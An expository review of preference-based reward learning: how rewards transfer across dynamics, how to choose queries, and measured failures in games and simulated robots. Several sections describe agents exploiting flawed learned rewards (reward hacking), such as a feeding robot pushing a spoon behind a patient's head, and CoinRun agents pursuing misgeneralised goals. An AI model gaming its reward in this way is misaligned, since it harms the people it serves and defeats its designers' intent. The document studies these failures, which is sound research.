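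The actions have almost no effect in either environment, so the learner can tell almost nothing from the experts' choices about which state they prefer. If b is 0.01, the second expert takes action 0 in state 0 about 49.8% of the time. An expert with the opposite reward, −1 for each step in state 1, would take it 50.2% of the time. The learner would need about 50,000 observed choices in that state for this gap to reach two standard errors. Under the opposite reward, the real expert's policy is only about 0.0001 worse than the best policy, so a learner that accepts near-optimal fits could easily infer the opposite reward.

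Under the new dynamics, action 0 keeps the agent in state 0, while action 1 moves it permanently to state 1. At each step in state 0, an agent with the opposite reward has about a 96% chance of staying there. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour calculate that it loses about 4.81 in discounted true reward, including the bonus for varied behaviour. The best possible total is about 16.2. (Their printed formula for the new dynamics seems to contain a misprint, since it gives a loss of about 1.1, while the dynamics described here give 4.81.) Half of the runs start in state 1, where the agent loses nothing. Those that start in state 0 lose 9.6 out of a possible 15.5.

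Ignoring constants, each expert's exact policy narrows the reward in this example to a line, which contains the true reward plus every possible amount of shaping in that expert's environment. The true reward lies where the two lines cross. With limited data, each line widens into a tube. If the lines are nearly parallel, the tubes overlap for a long way, and here the overlap contains both the true reward and its opposite.

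Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure how sharply the two sets of rewards cross with the second principal angle, θ₂, which generalises the angle between two lines. (The first principal angle is always zero because both sets include the constant shifts.) If both experts are within ε of optimal under the learned reward, they prove that the loss under any new dynamics is at most

ε / [ησ sin²(θ₂/2)],

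where η and σ are positive constants that depend on the problem. The factor 1/sin²(θ₂/2) is 2 when the angle is 90 degrees and about 13,000 when it is 1 degree. The rank condition holds whenever θ₂ is above zero, so it treats both cases alike.

Even at a large angle, the guarantee may be too weak to use. With the usual entropy bonus, the bound includes the factor exp(2R/[λ(1 − γ)]), where R is the largest reward. For the two-state example with λ = 1, this factor alone is about 485 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large and describe their conditions as sufficient for the worst case.

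Their experiment supports the general pattern. In a grid world, one expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind, and the wind pushed them off course with probability between 1% and 100%. The researchers tested the learned reward with a south wind, and again with no wind but with the actions relabelled. Stronger winds made the two training environments differ more, and the learned reward then transferred better to both tests. The world was small and artificial, and each expert gave between 1,000 and a million demonstrations, so the experiment gives little indication of how many a real robot would need.

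They also prove a guarantee for a single expert when the new dynamics are close to the old ones and the learner limits the size of the rewards it considers. This doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate's negative result, which allows rewards of any size. The guarantee fits the example of the slightly riskier ramp, where limiting rewards to between −10 and 10 kept the error small.

The angle depends only on the dynamics and the discount factor, so a designer with an accurate simulator can compute it before collecting any demonstrations. If the designer has to estimate the dynamics, the rank condition can be misleading, because Rolland and colleagues warn that rank is very sensitive to small errors. Two independent estimates of the same environment would usually differ enough to satisfy the condition, even though the second adds nothing. The angle between them would be close to zero, which would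 alert the designer.

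## Does asking only what matters now leave the agent unprepared?

Answering questions takes a person's time, which is a reason to have the agent ask only questions that could change its behaviour. Suppose the delivery robot serves one customer in summer and has two routes to the door, one taking 12 minutes on pavement and the other taking 9 minutes but crossing 5 metres of lawn. The pavement is better whenever the lawn weight is below −0.6. If the robot already knows that the weight is between −1 and −3, learning it more precisely would not change the route. A robot that chooses questions by information gain may keep asking anyway, because it is still uncertain about the weight.

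A query is decision-relevant if its answer could change what the agent does in the environments under consideration. An agent restricted to such queries asks fewer questions, but somebody has to decide which environments to consider. For example, if a delivery robot considers only this summer's deliveries, it may skip questions whose answers it will need later.

### Many weights, one behaviour

The lawn example is typical. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, drew 3,000 random lists of weights for a simulated car and measured two errors for each. The weight error depends on the angle between the drawn weights and the user's true ones. The path error compares the path the car would choose using the drawn weights with the best path. It is the extra penalty the chosen path receives under the user's true weights, as a fraction of the best path's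 penalty. The weight errors were spread evenly, but the path errors clustered around a few values because many different weights produced much the same driving.

*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point about policies, using the example of a cherry that every plausibly optimal policy reaches about equally often. Knowing what the cherry is worth doesn't help the agent choose between those policies. The paper's method is to find the two policies whose difference in total reward is most uncertain, then ask the question that reveals most about that difference.

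*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) draws a similar contrast for demonstrations. A learner designed to recover the reward may request precise values in states that the agent has already learned to avoid, which is unnecessary if the goal is only a good policy. Skipping those requests saves effort as long as the agent can keep avoiding those states.

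### The maximum-regret rule

Wilde and colleagues' rule looks for the most costly mix-up that is still plausible. It considers pairs of candidate weights, w₁ and w₂, with rewards R₁ and R₂ and best trajectories ξ₁ and ξ₂. In the form in which Ellis and colleagues restate it, the rule picks the pair that maximises

p(w₁) p(w₂) { [R₁(ξ₁) − R₁(ξ₂)] + [R₂(ξ₂) − R₂(ξ₁)] },

where p is the current posterior, and asks the person to choose between ξ₁ and ξ₂. The first bracket is the regret if w₁ is true and the agent acts on w₂, and the second is the regret for the opposite mistake. (The original version measures regret as a ratio of costs instead of a difference.)

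In the winter example, route A is 2 minutes faster than route B but crosses 4 metres of ice. A customer with an ice weight of 0 prefers A and would lose 2 by taking B. A customer with an ice weight of −3 prefers B and would lose 10 by taking A, so the two regrets add up to 12. The probabilities in the formula keep the rule from favouring extreme customers, and under the prior N(0,1) the highest-scoring pair has ice weights of about 0.7 and −0.7. In summer, two rewards that differ only in their ice weights have the same best route, so both regrets are zero and the rule gives no reason to ask about ice.

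Wilde and colleagues compared their maximum-regret rule with information gain using simulated users who sometimes made mistakes. In a driving task with four features, the two rules had about the same path error after ten questions, although information gain had learned the weights more accurately. With more features, the maximum-regret rule did better. In a longer version of the driving task, its mean and median path errors were close to zero after eight questions, while information gain still had a median error of about 5% after ten. In a third task, a robot crossed a building with 18 areas that a user might want it to use or avoid. The maximum-regret rule found the best path in nearly every run after five questions, while information gain still had a mean path error of about 15% after eight. The maximum-regret rule did this even though it learned the weights as badly as information gain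 did.

The questions were also easier to answer in the driving tasks. In the four-feature version, the simulated user picked the truly better path 94% of the time under the maximum-regret rule and 84% under information gain. This makes sense, since two paths are usually easy to tell apart when confusing them would be a serious mistake. But Wilde and colleagues did not test the rule on real people.

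The rule takes a lot of computation because it needs the best trajectory for every candidate reward. Wilde and colleagues computed these in advance for 200 sets of weights in the driving tasks. Ellis and colleagues see this requirement as a practical weakness, since finding the best trajectory can be hard even for a single reward.

### Asking until the candidate rewards agree

Ellis and colleagues let the designer define what it means for two rewards to be similar enough. The designer supplies an alignment measure f(R, R′), which is high when the two rewards agree in the respects that matter. Ideally the learner would maximise the agreement between its learned reward and the true one. It doesn't know the true one, so it lets each candidate in the posterior take a turn as the truth and maximises

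E[f(R_w, R_w′)], with w and w′ drawn independently from the posterior.

To choose the next question, the learner estimates what this average would be after each possible answer q, and gives question Q the score

Σ_q E[P(q | Q, w) P(q | Q, w′) f(R_w, R_w′)] / E[P(q | Q, w)].

These expectations use the posterior from before the question is asked. A pair of candidates counts towards an answer to the extent that both would have given it, so a question scores well if candidates that would give the same answer also agree in the ways that matter. The learner can compute this from one sample of candidates from the current posterior, without finding optimal trajectories.

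Suppose f is 1 when two rewards rank the same winter route first and 0 otherwise. Before anyone asks about ice, a reward drawn from the posterior ranks A first with probability 69% and B first with probability 31%, so two draws agree 57% of the time. A perfect answer to the choice between A and B would raise this to 100%. If f covers only summer routes, rewards that differ only in how they value ice already agree completely, so asking about ice can't increase their agreement.

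Ellis and colleagues use three alignment measures. The first uses log-likelihood to check whether each reward predicts the answers that a person with the other reward would give. The second, EPIC, is a distance between reward functions that ignores differences that don't change the best policy, such as potential shaping. The third, ρ-projection, compares how two rewards rank a list of trajectories. For the first and third, the designer supplies questions or trajectories from the deployment environment, so the robot can choose questions about one environment for their value in another.

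Information gain is a special case. If f is the log of the posterior probability of the weights, the score selects the same questions as information gain.

### What an answer about ice is worth

Agreement has no natural exchange rate with a customer's time. To decide whether a question is worth asking, the robot can calculate how much the answer would improve its later choices. Without asking about ice, it takes route A in winter, which is better than B by 2 minutes on average. With a perfect answer, it would take A when 2 + 4w is positive and B otherwise, where w is the ice weight. The gain per delivery is

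E[max(2 + 4w, 0)] − 2 ≈ 2.79 − 2 = 0.79 minutes,

with w drawn from N(0,1). In summer the gain is 0, because no answer about ice would change the route.

Suppose the question takes 5 minutes of the customer's time and the robot will make 100 deliveries in the deployment environment. The answer is worth 79 minutes if that environment is certain to be icy, and 79p minutes if it is icy with probability p, so the question is worth asking once p is above about 6%. A robot that considers only its current summer deliveries in effect sets p to zero.

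The same sum works for any question and any list of environments:

value(Q) = Σ_e P(e) N_e { E_q[max_ξ E[R(ξ) | q]] − max_ξ E[R(ξ)] } − cost(Q).

Here P(e) is the probability of environment e, N_e is the number of decisions the agent would make there, and the maximum runs over the trajectories available in e. The part in braces is the expected reward of the best choice after the answer, minus the expected reward of the best choice without it.

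A real answer can be mistaken, so it is worth a little less than a perfect one. If the customer chooses between A and B according to the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1, one answer is worth about 0.67 minutes per delivery, and the threshold rises to about 7.5%.

The prior matters more. If its standard deviation were 3 instead of 1, a perfect answer would be worth 3.85 minutes per delivery, and the question would be worth asking at a 1.3% chance of ice. A network whose weight decay has reduced the ice weight to zero would calculate the answer's value as zero, even with a forecast of winter. To ask the right questions about the future, a robot therefore needs an accurate estimate of its own uncertainty as well as a forecast.

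### When information gain is better insurance

The robot could instead ignore forecasts and learn all the weights as well as possible. Whether this helps depends on which questions it can ask.

Suppose the pavement to the customer's door closes for repairs in August. The robot must choose between the 9-minute route over 5 metres of lawn and a 20-minute detour. The lawn is better if its weight is above −2.2, so whether the weight is −1 or −3, which had no effect on the route before the repairs, now determines which route is better. If the robot thinks the two weights equally likely, it takes the lawn, and a customer whose weight is −3 loses the equivalent of 4 minutes. The robot could have prevented this in July by asking the customer to choose between the lawn route and a pavement route 10 minutes longer. A customer whose weight is −1 would have chosen the lawn 99% of the time, and one whose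 weight is −3 would have chosen the pavement equally often. The question would have scored highly on information gain, but a robot that counted only July's decisions would have skipped it.

If the robot can show only summer routes, choosing questions by information gain won't help it learn the ice weight, because none of those questions is about ice. If it could show the customer a simulated icy route, asking them to choose between A and B would have an information gain of about 0.53 bits. The gain would be the same in July, in January and in a city that never freezes, because it doesn't depend on where the robot will work.

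Trying to learn every weight prepares the agent only for changes that the available questions already cover. To prepare it for other changes, the designer has to change what the agent can ask about. Tung and colleagues do this by also choosing the environment in which the agent asks, while they still use information gain.

A mathematical guarantee has the same limit. Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019) studied an agent that learns the reward and the dynamics together in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. In each round, the agent draws two combinations of reward and dynamics from its posterior, follows the best policy for each, and asks a person which of the two resulting trajectories they prefer. The researchers prove that, under their assumptions, the agent's policies converge with high probability to the best one.

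The proof leaves out what Novoseller and colleagues call irrelevant dimensions of the reward. A direction v is irrelevant under the true dynamics if every policy has the same expected total of v, so removing it from the reward doesn't change which policy is best. One example is a reward for weather that the agent can't influence. The proof also leaves out states the agent can't reach.

Asking only about relevant dimensions is correct in a fixed environment, where an irrelevant dimension causes no regret. But ice counts as irrelevant in summer, because every summer policy crosses zero metres of it. The agent can therefore learn to behave perfectly in summer, with a proof that it will, and still know nothing about preferences over ice. If the dynamics change, the list of irrelevant dimensions must be worked out again, and the agent may have no answers about a dimension that has become relevant.

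In a similar case, Wilde and colleagues generated 200 estimates of each of 40 simulated users' weights and measured how well an estimate's path error and weight error in training predicted its path error in new situations. In the four-feature driving task, where the new situations differed in the starting state of another car, the correlations were 0.92 for path error and 0.28 for weight error. In the longer version they were 0.80 and 0.27. An estimate that was good enough for one driving decision was usually good enough for the next, because both depended on the same features, such as speed and distance to the other car.

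In the building with 18 areas, neither error predicted anything. Each feature described one area, so the robot learned too little from a trip between two points about areas that only other trips would use. These results are about estimates in general, not about either rule for choosing questions, but they suggest that learning only what current decisions need carries over well to later decisions that depend on the same features and badly to those that depend on different ones.

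Some evidence supports using information gain when a designer can't say much about deployment. Zhou and Biyik tested three acquisition functions (information gain, disagreement and entropy) with five learning methods. Information gain was the only one whose questions did at least as well as random ones for all five methods. None of the three uses a forecast, so the results don't show how information gain compares with rules that do.

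*Bayesian Meta-Learning with Expert Feedback for Task-Shift Adaptation through Causal Embeddings* (2026) compared choosing questions by information gain with choosing them at random when a learner used an expert's answers to work out a new task. For tasks far from the training tasks, choosing by information gain reduced the error faster and to a lower final level. For tasks close to them, it made little difference. The expert answered questions about the new task itself, which the summer robot cannot arrange.

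### Choosing questions with the deployment environment in mind

Ellis and colleagues tested their rule in three experiments where the learner asked about one environment and then used the reward in another.

In the first experiment, each trajectory was a list of 15 numbers, one per feature. In the training environment, all 15 followed the bell curve N(0,1). In the deployment environment, five kept that distribution and the other ten took values very close to −1 or 1. Over 50 randomly generated true rewards, the versions based on log-likelihood and on ρ-projection beat information gain by a wide margin on both measures. Each also did best on the measure it was designed to maximise. The shift was fairly mild because it changed the shape of the ten features' distribution but kept their mean at 0 and their variance at almost exactly 1.

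In the second experiment, a feeding task, the learner asked about a Sawyer arm and used the reward on a Jaco arm. The learner had to discover where the patient wanted the spoon. The reward was the negative distance between the arm's end and that position, which makes it nonlinear in the unknown position. All three versions of the method beat information gain on all three alignment measures.

In the third experiment, Ellis and colleagues used comments from two Reddit forums, one for veterinary questions and one for philosophy questions. They scored each comment on features such as sentiment, readability and relevance to the original post. The learner asked about the veterinary comments and then judged the philosophy ones. Again, both versions tested did better than information gain. Here the log-likelihood version did best even on the measure that the ρ-projection version was built to maximise.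 Ellis and colleagues suggest this may be a side effect of choosing questions one at a time.

In these experiments, the method reportedly improved on information gain by up to 85% in learning rewards that transfer well. The comments were real, but a program generated the answers from randomly drawn weights that stood for different views of good writing. The results therefore don't show how much the method would help with people, whose judgements may not fit any weighted sum of readability scores.

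The experiments also leave out the hardest case, a feature like ice that no training question could show. All 15 synthetic features varied in training, so the learner could have found out about any of them by asking enough questions. Likewise, the Sawyer arm could reach varied positions, and the veterinary comments varied in tone and readability. The method made better use of a limited number of questions because it took into account where the reward would be used.

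In that case, even a perfect forecast is not enough. Suppose the designer gives the robot an accurate list of winter routes for its alignment measure but lets it ask only about summer routes. If the prior treats the ice weight as independent of the others, two draws from the posterior still agree on the winter choice 57% of the time, whatever the robot asks. The robot cannot fix this, but the designer can detect it if the alignment score stays low on the winter routes while the summer answers become easy to predict. Held-out accuracy would not reveal the problem, and the alignment score does so only if the posterior has kept its uncertainty about ice.

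### When the forecast is wrong

All the rules that look ahead depend on someone's forecast. If the designer puts the chance of an icy deployment at 1%, the ice question is worth 0.8 minutes and takes 5 to ask, so the robot is right not to ask it. If the deployment is icy anyway, a customer with an ice weight of −3 loses 10 minutes on every delivery, or 1,000 minutes over 100 deliveries. Ellis and colleagues' method has the same problem if the designer's list of deployment trajectories comes from a mild winter. It then skips the ice question even if the robot has an icy route to show, and information gain would have been the safer choice.

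The designer doesn't have to rely on a single forecast. The value formula sums over environments, so even a small chance of ice counts a little, and including a few icy routes in the deployment list would have a similar effect. But the sum can't include an environment that nobody thought of.

In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) use a record of past teaching instead of a forecast. Their robot first learns from demonstrations, then uses an earlier method to diagnose which features the person taught well, which the person neglected, and which are irrelevant to the task. The new prior keeps what the robot learned about the well-taught features, is flat for the neglected ones, and holds the irrelevant ones close to zero. The robot then chooses questions by information gain, so most of them are about the neglected features, where it is most uncertain.

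In simulations with a robot arm carrying a utensil or a cup of coffee, this prior beat ordinary information gain by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, averaged over 20 set-ups. It also led to better rewards after ten questions in a study with 12 people, although the researchers gave the robot the correct diagnosis in that study.

When the method mistook a well-taught feature for a neglected one, it reset the mean of that feature's weight to zero, and the robot started out worse until new answers replaced the lost information. The opposite mistake, dismissing a feature that matters, could be more serious. The robot uses a language model to estimate from a description of the task how likely each feature is to be irrelevant. If the task were a summer delivery round and the model rated ice as irrelevant, the prior would hold the ice weight near zero and the robot would have little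 reason to ask about it. In the simulations, every irrelevant feature did have a weight of zero.

Merker and colleagues also found that questions can be too narrow. In some runs, the robot told the simulated person to consider only the neglected features when answering. With one neglected feature, performance peaked after a few questions and then declined. The answers showed how the person felt about that feature but not how to weigh it against the others. Some of the 12 human participants had a similar complaint, and one was unsure how much priority to give the named feature. To choose between A and B, the delivery robot would need to know how many minutes a customer would give up to avoid ice, not just that the customer dislikes it.

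## Which failures have been measured in games and simulated robots?

The delivery robot's losses were calculated, but researchers have measured similar failures in video games and simulated robots. There, they can write the true reward and measure exactly how much of it an agent loses. A program that knows the true reward usually answers the preference queries too, which makes it practical to collect tens of thousands of comparisons.

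An agent can do badly in one of these experiments for four reasons. A feature may never have varied in the questions, like ice in summer. It may have varied only together with another feature, like wet ground and lawn. The reward may be right but the policy may have generalised wrongly. For example, a robot whose customers always lived at the end of the street may have learned to drive to the end of every street. Finally, optimisation may have led the agent to behaviour unlike anything in the comparisons, even though the environment hasn't changed.

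These causes can combine. Optimisation does harm only where the learned reward is wrong, and a feature that never varied is one reason it can be wrong. But the repairs differ, because more questions can correct a reward and can't help an agent that fails to maximise a correct one. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) distinguished a bad reward from a badly trained agent by comparing the learned reward of the failed policy with that of a policy trained on the true reward. If the failed policy scores higher, the agent has successfully maximised a bad reward, and if it scores lower, the agent has failed to find the behaviour that the learned reward favours.

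### Endless rallies in Pong

In the main experiments of *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano and colleagues kept asking preference questions throughout training. To test whether this mattered, they also trained agents using only answers collected at the beginning. The Atari tests used about 5,500 simulated answers each. In Pong, a table-tennis game, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

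Christiano and colleagues explain that the situations an agent encounters change as it trains, so the early comparisons captured only part of the true reward. The missing part is probably the value of winning a point. An untrained player loses almost every rally, so the early one-to-two-second clips would show many lost points and very few wins. A reward of −1 for losing a point and 0 for winning one fits such clips about as well as the true reward, which is −1 for losing and 1 for winning.

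The two rewards favour different play once the agent improves. Under the true reward, an agent that wins 60% of rallies earns 0.2 points per rally on average. Under the partial reward, the same agent loses an average of 0.4 points for each rally that ends and nothing for one that never ends, so its best choice is to prolong the rally.

On this reading, the main cause is that one feature, the number of won points, hardly varied in the questions. Optimisation also contributed, since only a trained player can keep a rally going. But collecting all the comparisons early changes more about the clips than the number of won points, so the experiment is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

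### Robots that followed the wrong feature

Tien and colleagues studied what they call causal confusion, in which a learner credits a feature that only accompanies what the person wants. They took a policy trained on the true reward, replaced between 0% and 100% of its actions with random ones, and recorded the resulting trajectories. A program compared the trajectories by their true reward. The researchers then trained a neural network on these comparisons to learn a reward, and trained new policies on that reward for a million steps. They averaged the results over three runs.

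| Task | Held-out accuracy with 52,326 comparisons | Success with 780 comparisons | Success with 7,140 | Success with 52,326 | Success with the true reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 4.0% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 5.7% | 43.7% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 0% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the failed policy received a higher learned reward than the policy trained on the true reward. In the reaching task with the most comparisons, the failed policy received a learned reward of 45.0 and the other policy received 3.4, although their true rewards were −42.7 and −5.6. The failures therefore came from the learned reward, not from poor optimisation.

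In the feeding task, most trajectories brought the spoon to the mouth from the front. Let x be the spoon's position relative to the mouth along this line, negative in front and positive behind. The true reward falls as the distance |x| grows, and x equals −|x| as long as the spoon stays in front. At 20 centimetres in front of the mouth, both are −20, but at 20 centimetres behind it, x is 20 while −|x| is still −20. The learned reward increased with x, so the robot moved the spoon to the mouth and then on behind the patient's head. This is the same problem as with the lawn and the wet ground, because the two features agreed in nearly all the training data.

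The arm in the reaching task folded up and spun very fast. In the training data, faster joint movement was correlated with slightly higher rewards, so the network gave speed a small positive weight. The error mattered little at ordinary speeds, but in optimising the learned reward, the agent increased its speed until this term outweighed the rest.

To test this explanation, Tien and colleagues removed the inputs that had no effect on the true reward, such as joint speed. Performance in the reaching task improved greatly, and it got worse almost in proportion to the number of irrelevant inputs they left in. Removing the irrelevant inputs also raised held-out accuracy slightly, so the comparisons contained some evidence that joint speed didn't matter, but too little for the network to learn from. In the feeding task, removing irrelevant inputs didn't help, because the misleading input was the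 spoon's position, which does affect the true reward.

The scratching task doesn't fit any of the four causes well. A successful scratch requires the robot to touch the right spot, move far enough from its last point of contact and not press too hard. The comparisons covered scratching and the network received all the necessary measurements, but it did not learn to combine them. When the researchers added an input that recorded whether a scratch had occurred, performance rose sharply.

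Occasional wrong answers made causal confusion worse. In one test, a simulated person who followed the Bradley-Terry model gave the wrong answer in fewer than 3% of comparisons. Such errors left held-out accuracy high but led to much worse policies. For the feeding task, Tien and colleagues measured the EPIC distance between each learned reward and the true one, which ignores differences such as potential shaping. On the training trajectories, the reward learned with errors was closer to the true reward than the one learned without them, at a distance of 0.136 against 0.165. On the behaviour that the agents produced in training, it was further away, at 0.164 against 0.130, so a developer who looked only at the training trajectories would have picked the worse reward.

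The check on policies also showed that one failure occurred because the agent could not maximise a reasonable learned reward. With the largest dataset for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the learned reward scored the good policy at 816 and the failed one at 191. The true reward in this task was easier to learn because it depends mainly on forward speed, which was one of the network's inputs.

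In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) planted misleading correlations in six grid-world tasks. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves and settles when it stops. If the agent goes straight to the goal and stops there, calm water is a sign of success. An agent trained on a reward for calm water can then stop anywhere. The training and test environments are the same in these tasks, so a new environment can't be the cause of the failure. In the other three tasks, the goal usually has the same position or colour in training but not in the test.

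The standard method's results varied widely between runs. In a task where the agent must cross a row of lava, the method's average return was 8.7, with a standard deviation of 12.8 over five runs. Chen and colleagues report that the main difference between good and bad results was how often a run learned the misleading goal. So the same questions and answers can produce a good or bad reward, depending on chance in training.

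### Rewards that fail a new agent

An agent can perform well even when its learned reward is useless for training other agents. Researchers usually train the reward and the agent together, so the reward only has to be accurate for the behaviour that this agent tries. To test the reward itself, they freeze it and train a new agent on it from scratch.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained new agents on fixed rewards learned in successful runs of nine games. The new agents never did significantly better than the originals, and in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye they did much worse. In those three games, predicted reward rose as the game score collapsed, because the agents had found behaviour for which the learned reward was too high. The games had not changed, so the failure came from optimisation taking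 the agents outside the data. In the original runs, new comparisons kept including the agent's latest behaviour, so the answers could correct such errors as they arose.

McKinney, Duan and colleagues examined these failures more closely in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They trained HalfCheetah agents with 2,000 comparisons each and varied the amount of practice from 1 million to 8 million steps. For each amount, they learned ten rewards and trained five new agents on each reward. As practice increased, the original agents performed better, but the new agents trained on the learned rewards performed worse.

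McKinney and colleagues hypothesise that the comparisons explain this effect. With 8 million steps, the original agent was soon running well, and most of the clips showed good running. With 1 million, the clips ranged from poor to good running. A new agent starts with random movements, and the first set of comparisons included little of this behaviour. The new agent can therefore be outside the data from its first step, before any optimisation. They did not find the same effect in a small grid world.

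The failure in another of their experiments is easier to diagnose. A 20-by-20 grid has two rooms joined by a narrow doorway, and the agent earns reward by staying in the inside room. The original agent usually stayed there, so few comparisons showed the outside room. The learned reward gave some outside cells very high values. Some new agents did much better than the originals, but nearly as many did much worse, earning almost no reward.

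In this experiment, the network has a separate input for each cell, which is 1 when the agent is in the cell and 0 otherwise. The input for an unvisited cell is zero in every comparison, so without weight decay, the weights on that input keep their random starting values. If these weights make the network overrate even one cell, that is enough to attract an agent that can stay there.

Averaging the rewards from five networks solved the problem in this grid, and every new agent did at least as well as the original. To see why, suppose the outside room has 200 unvisited cells, and each network's errors there are independent draws from N(0,1). The largest of the 200 errors is about 2.7 on average. Averaging five networks divides this by √5, giving about 1.2, which is less likely to exceed the reward for staying inside. This worked because the agent really was better off inside. The average contains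 no new information about the outside room, so it would not have revealed something valuable there.

### CoinRun: the right reward and the wrong goal

In CoinRun, a computer game with randomly generated levels, a character starts on the left and avoids obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The agents received a reward of 10 for getting the coin and no other reward. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, usually ignoring the coin.

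This experiment is only an analogy for preference learning, because it involved no preference questions and no learned reward. The reward was correct in both training and the test. But in training, "get the coin" and "run to the end" always earned the same reward, so the agent had no experience that could distinguish the two goals. This resembles the summer answers, which fit several ice weights equally well. The difference is that an agent that replanned with the correct reward would go to the coin, but CoinRun agents follow a policy fixed by training.

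Counting coins can hide this failure, because an agent running to the right often picks up the coin on the way. In a replication, *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of the changed levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small advantage may come from better avoidance of monsters and lava, since the trained agent kept moving right even after passing the coin.

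When training leaves the goal ambiguous, different parts of the same agent can learn different goals. Langosco and colleagues trained the policy with the help of a second network, the critic, which predicts future reward. The critic gave its highest values to positions next to the wall at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made this wall passable, the policy carried on through it all 114 times the agent reached it, because it had learned to move right rather than to reach the wall that the critic valued.

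In another test, an agent trained to find a yellow line in a maze had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, excluding runs where the red line blocked the way to the gem. The training data fit both a preference for yellow and a preference for lines, so a designer who wanted lines would have had no warning that the network had happened to favour colour.

A policy can learn the wrong goal even when the two goals earn different rewards in training. In a maze with keys and chests, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so finding keys was usually the hard part. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless.

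### Did more data remove the failures?

More comparisons helped much less than one would expect from their number. The 52,326 comparisons in the largest dataset used by Tien and colleagues are all the possible pairs of 324 trajectories. For a linear reward, the difference in features between any two trajectories is a combination of the 323 differences between the first trajectory and each of the others. If a feature has the same value in all 324 trajectories, its weight in the reward therefore stays unknown however many of these pairs are compared. The trajectories were also noisy versions of one policy's behaviour, so they were unlikely to include a spoon moving deliberately behind a patient's head.

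The larger datasets did help in the feeding task, where success rose from 5.7% to 60.3%, possibly because some of the extra trajectories showed the spoon in informative places. In the other two tasks, success never rose above 10%.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels, agents became much more likely to pursue it in the test, and more randomisation helped further. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level. Their agent learned to find coins anywhere, including in parts of the level where it had never seen one.

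When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, it went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Varying the cheese's position over a larger region during training improved the results, but the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

Choosing questions by information gain was not a reliable remedy either. In four of the six tasks used by Chen and colleagues, it gave a lower average return than the standard method, though many of the differences could be due to chance. Their own method uses information gain to pick a recording, then collects enough answers to place it in a complete ranking of those seen so far. The average return in the lava task rose from 8.7 to 17.7. The method also had the highest average in four other tasks, but the statistical evidence is weak, with only five runs per task.

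Asking about the agent's latest behaviour has had mixed results. Christiano and colleagues found that it worked much better than asking only at the start, and Ibarz and colleagues saw agents persistently exploit the learned reward only when they froze it. But in a test they describe as preliminary, Tien and colleagues ran 50 rounds of recording ten new trajectories, adding comparisons and continuing training, and the agent still performed poorly. The tasks and training schedules differ too much to say why the results disagree.

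They also tried to keep the agent near the training data by penalising unfamiliar behaviour. A second network estimated how unfamiliar each action was. The penalty made performance worse, because the agent also exploited errors in the second network.

A newer method uses comparisons where optimisation is likely to have gone wrong. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) learn a correction to a reward written by a designer. In each round they train an agent on the current reward and compare its trajectories with those of a reference policy, such as one already in use. If the original reward ranks a pair wrongly, the correction is meant to lower the score of the worse trajectory rather than raise the score of the better one. If the ranking is correct, the correction is meant to leave both scores unchanged.

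On a set of tasks where optimising the written reward leads to bad behaviour, this method matched or beat every alternative tested, and needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. The comparisons come mainly from each round's agent and the reference policy, so the method can correct errors those agents find, but a later agent may find others.

### How strong is the evidence?

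CoinRun provides the cleanest test of variety, because the researchers changed how often the coin moved and measured the effect on the agent's goal. But it tests how a policy generalises, not how a learner interprets answers. Among the preference experiments, the reaching task provides the best evidence that correlated features caused a failure, because the researchers directly removed the suspected cause, the irrelevant inputs, and the agent improved.

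The evidence is less direct for a feature that never varied. The outside room is one example, but that experiment changed the number of networks and not the questions. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, ruled out mistakes in the answers by training a network on the true reward values. The network's output closely matched the true reward in its original grid world. In an altered world with an object that destroys the goal, an agent following that output would have gone to the object and received a true return of zero. This shows that even perfect information about one environment can leave the learned reward wrong in another, but the experiment involved no preference queries.

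A direct test would train two learners on the same number of questions, let the feature vary for only one of them, and then compare the learned rewards in an environment where the feature matters. None of these studies did this. Ellis and colleagues also moved a learned reward to a new environment, but every feature could vary in their training questions. An unvaried feature cancels out mathematically, which needs no experiment to confirm. But how often this explains failures in practice, and how much reward agents lose because of it, has not been measured.

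None of the preference experiments that produced these failures used answers from real people. Christiano et al. and Ibarz et al. did hire people to answer questions in other runs, usually one run per task. In Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, human answers led to clearly worse results than simulated ones. One reason was that people tried to encourage promising behaviour, such as exploring in a particular direction, and the learned reward then trapped the agent in repetitive movements. A simulated judge would not make this error, which lies in the answers and could occur alongside any gap in the questions.

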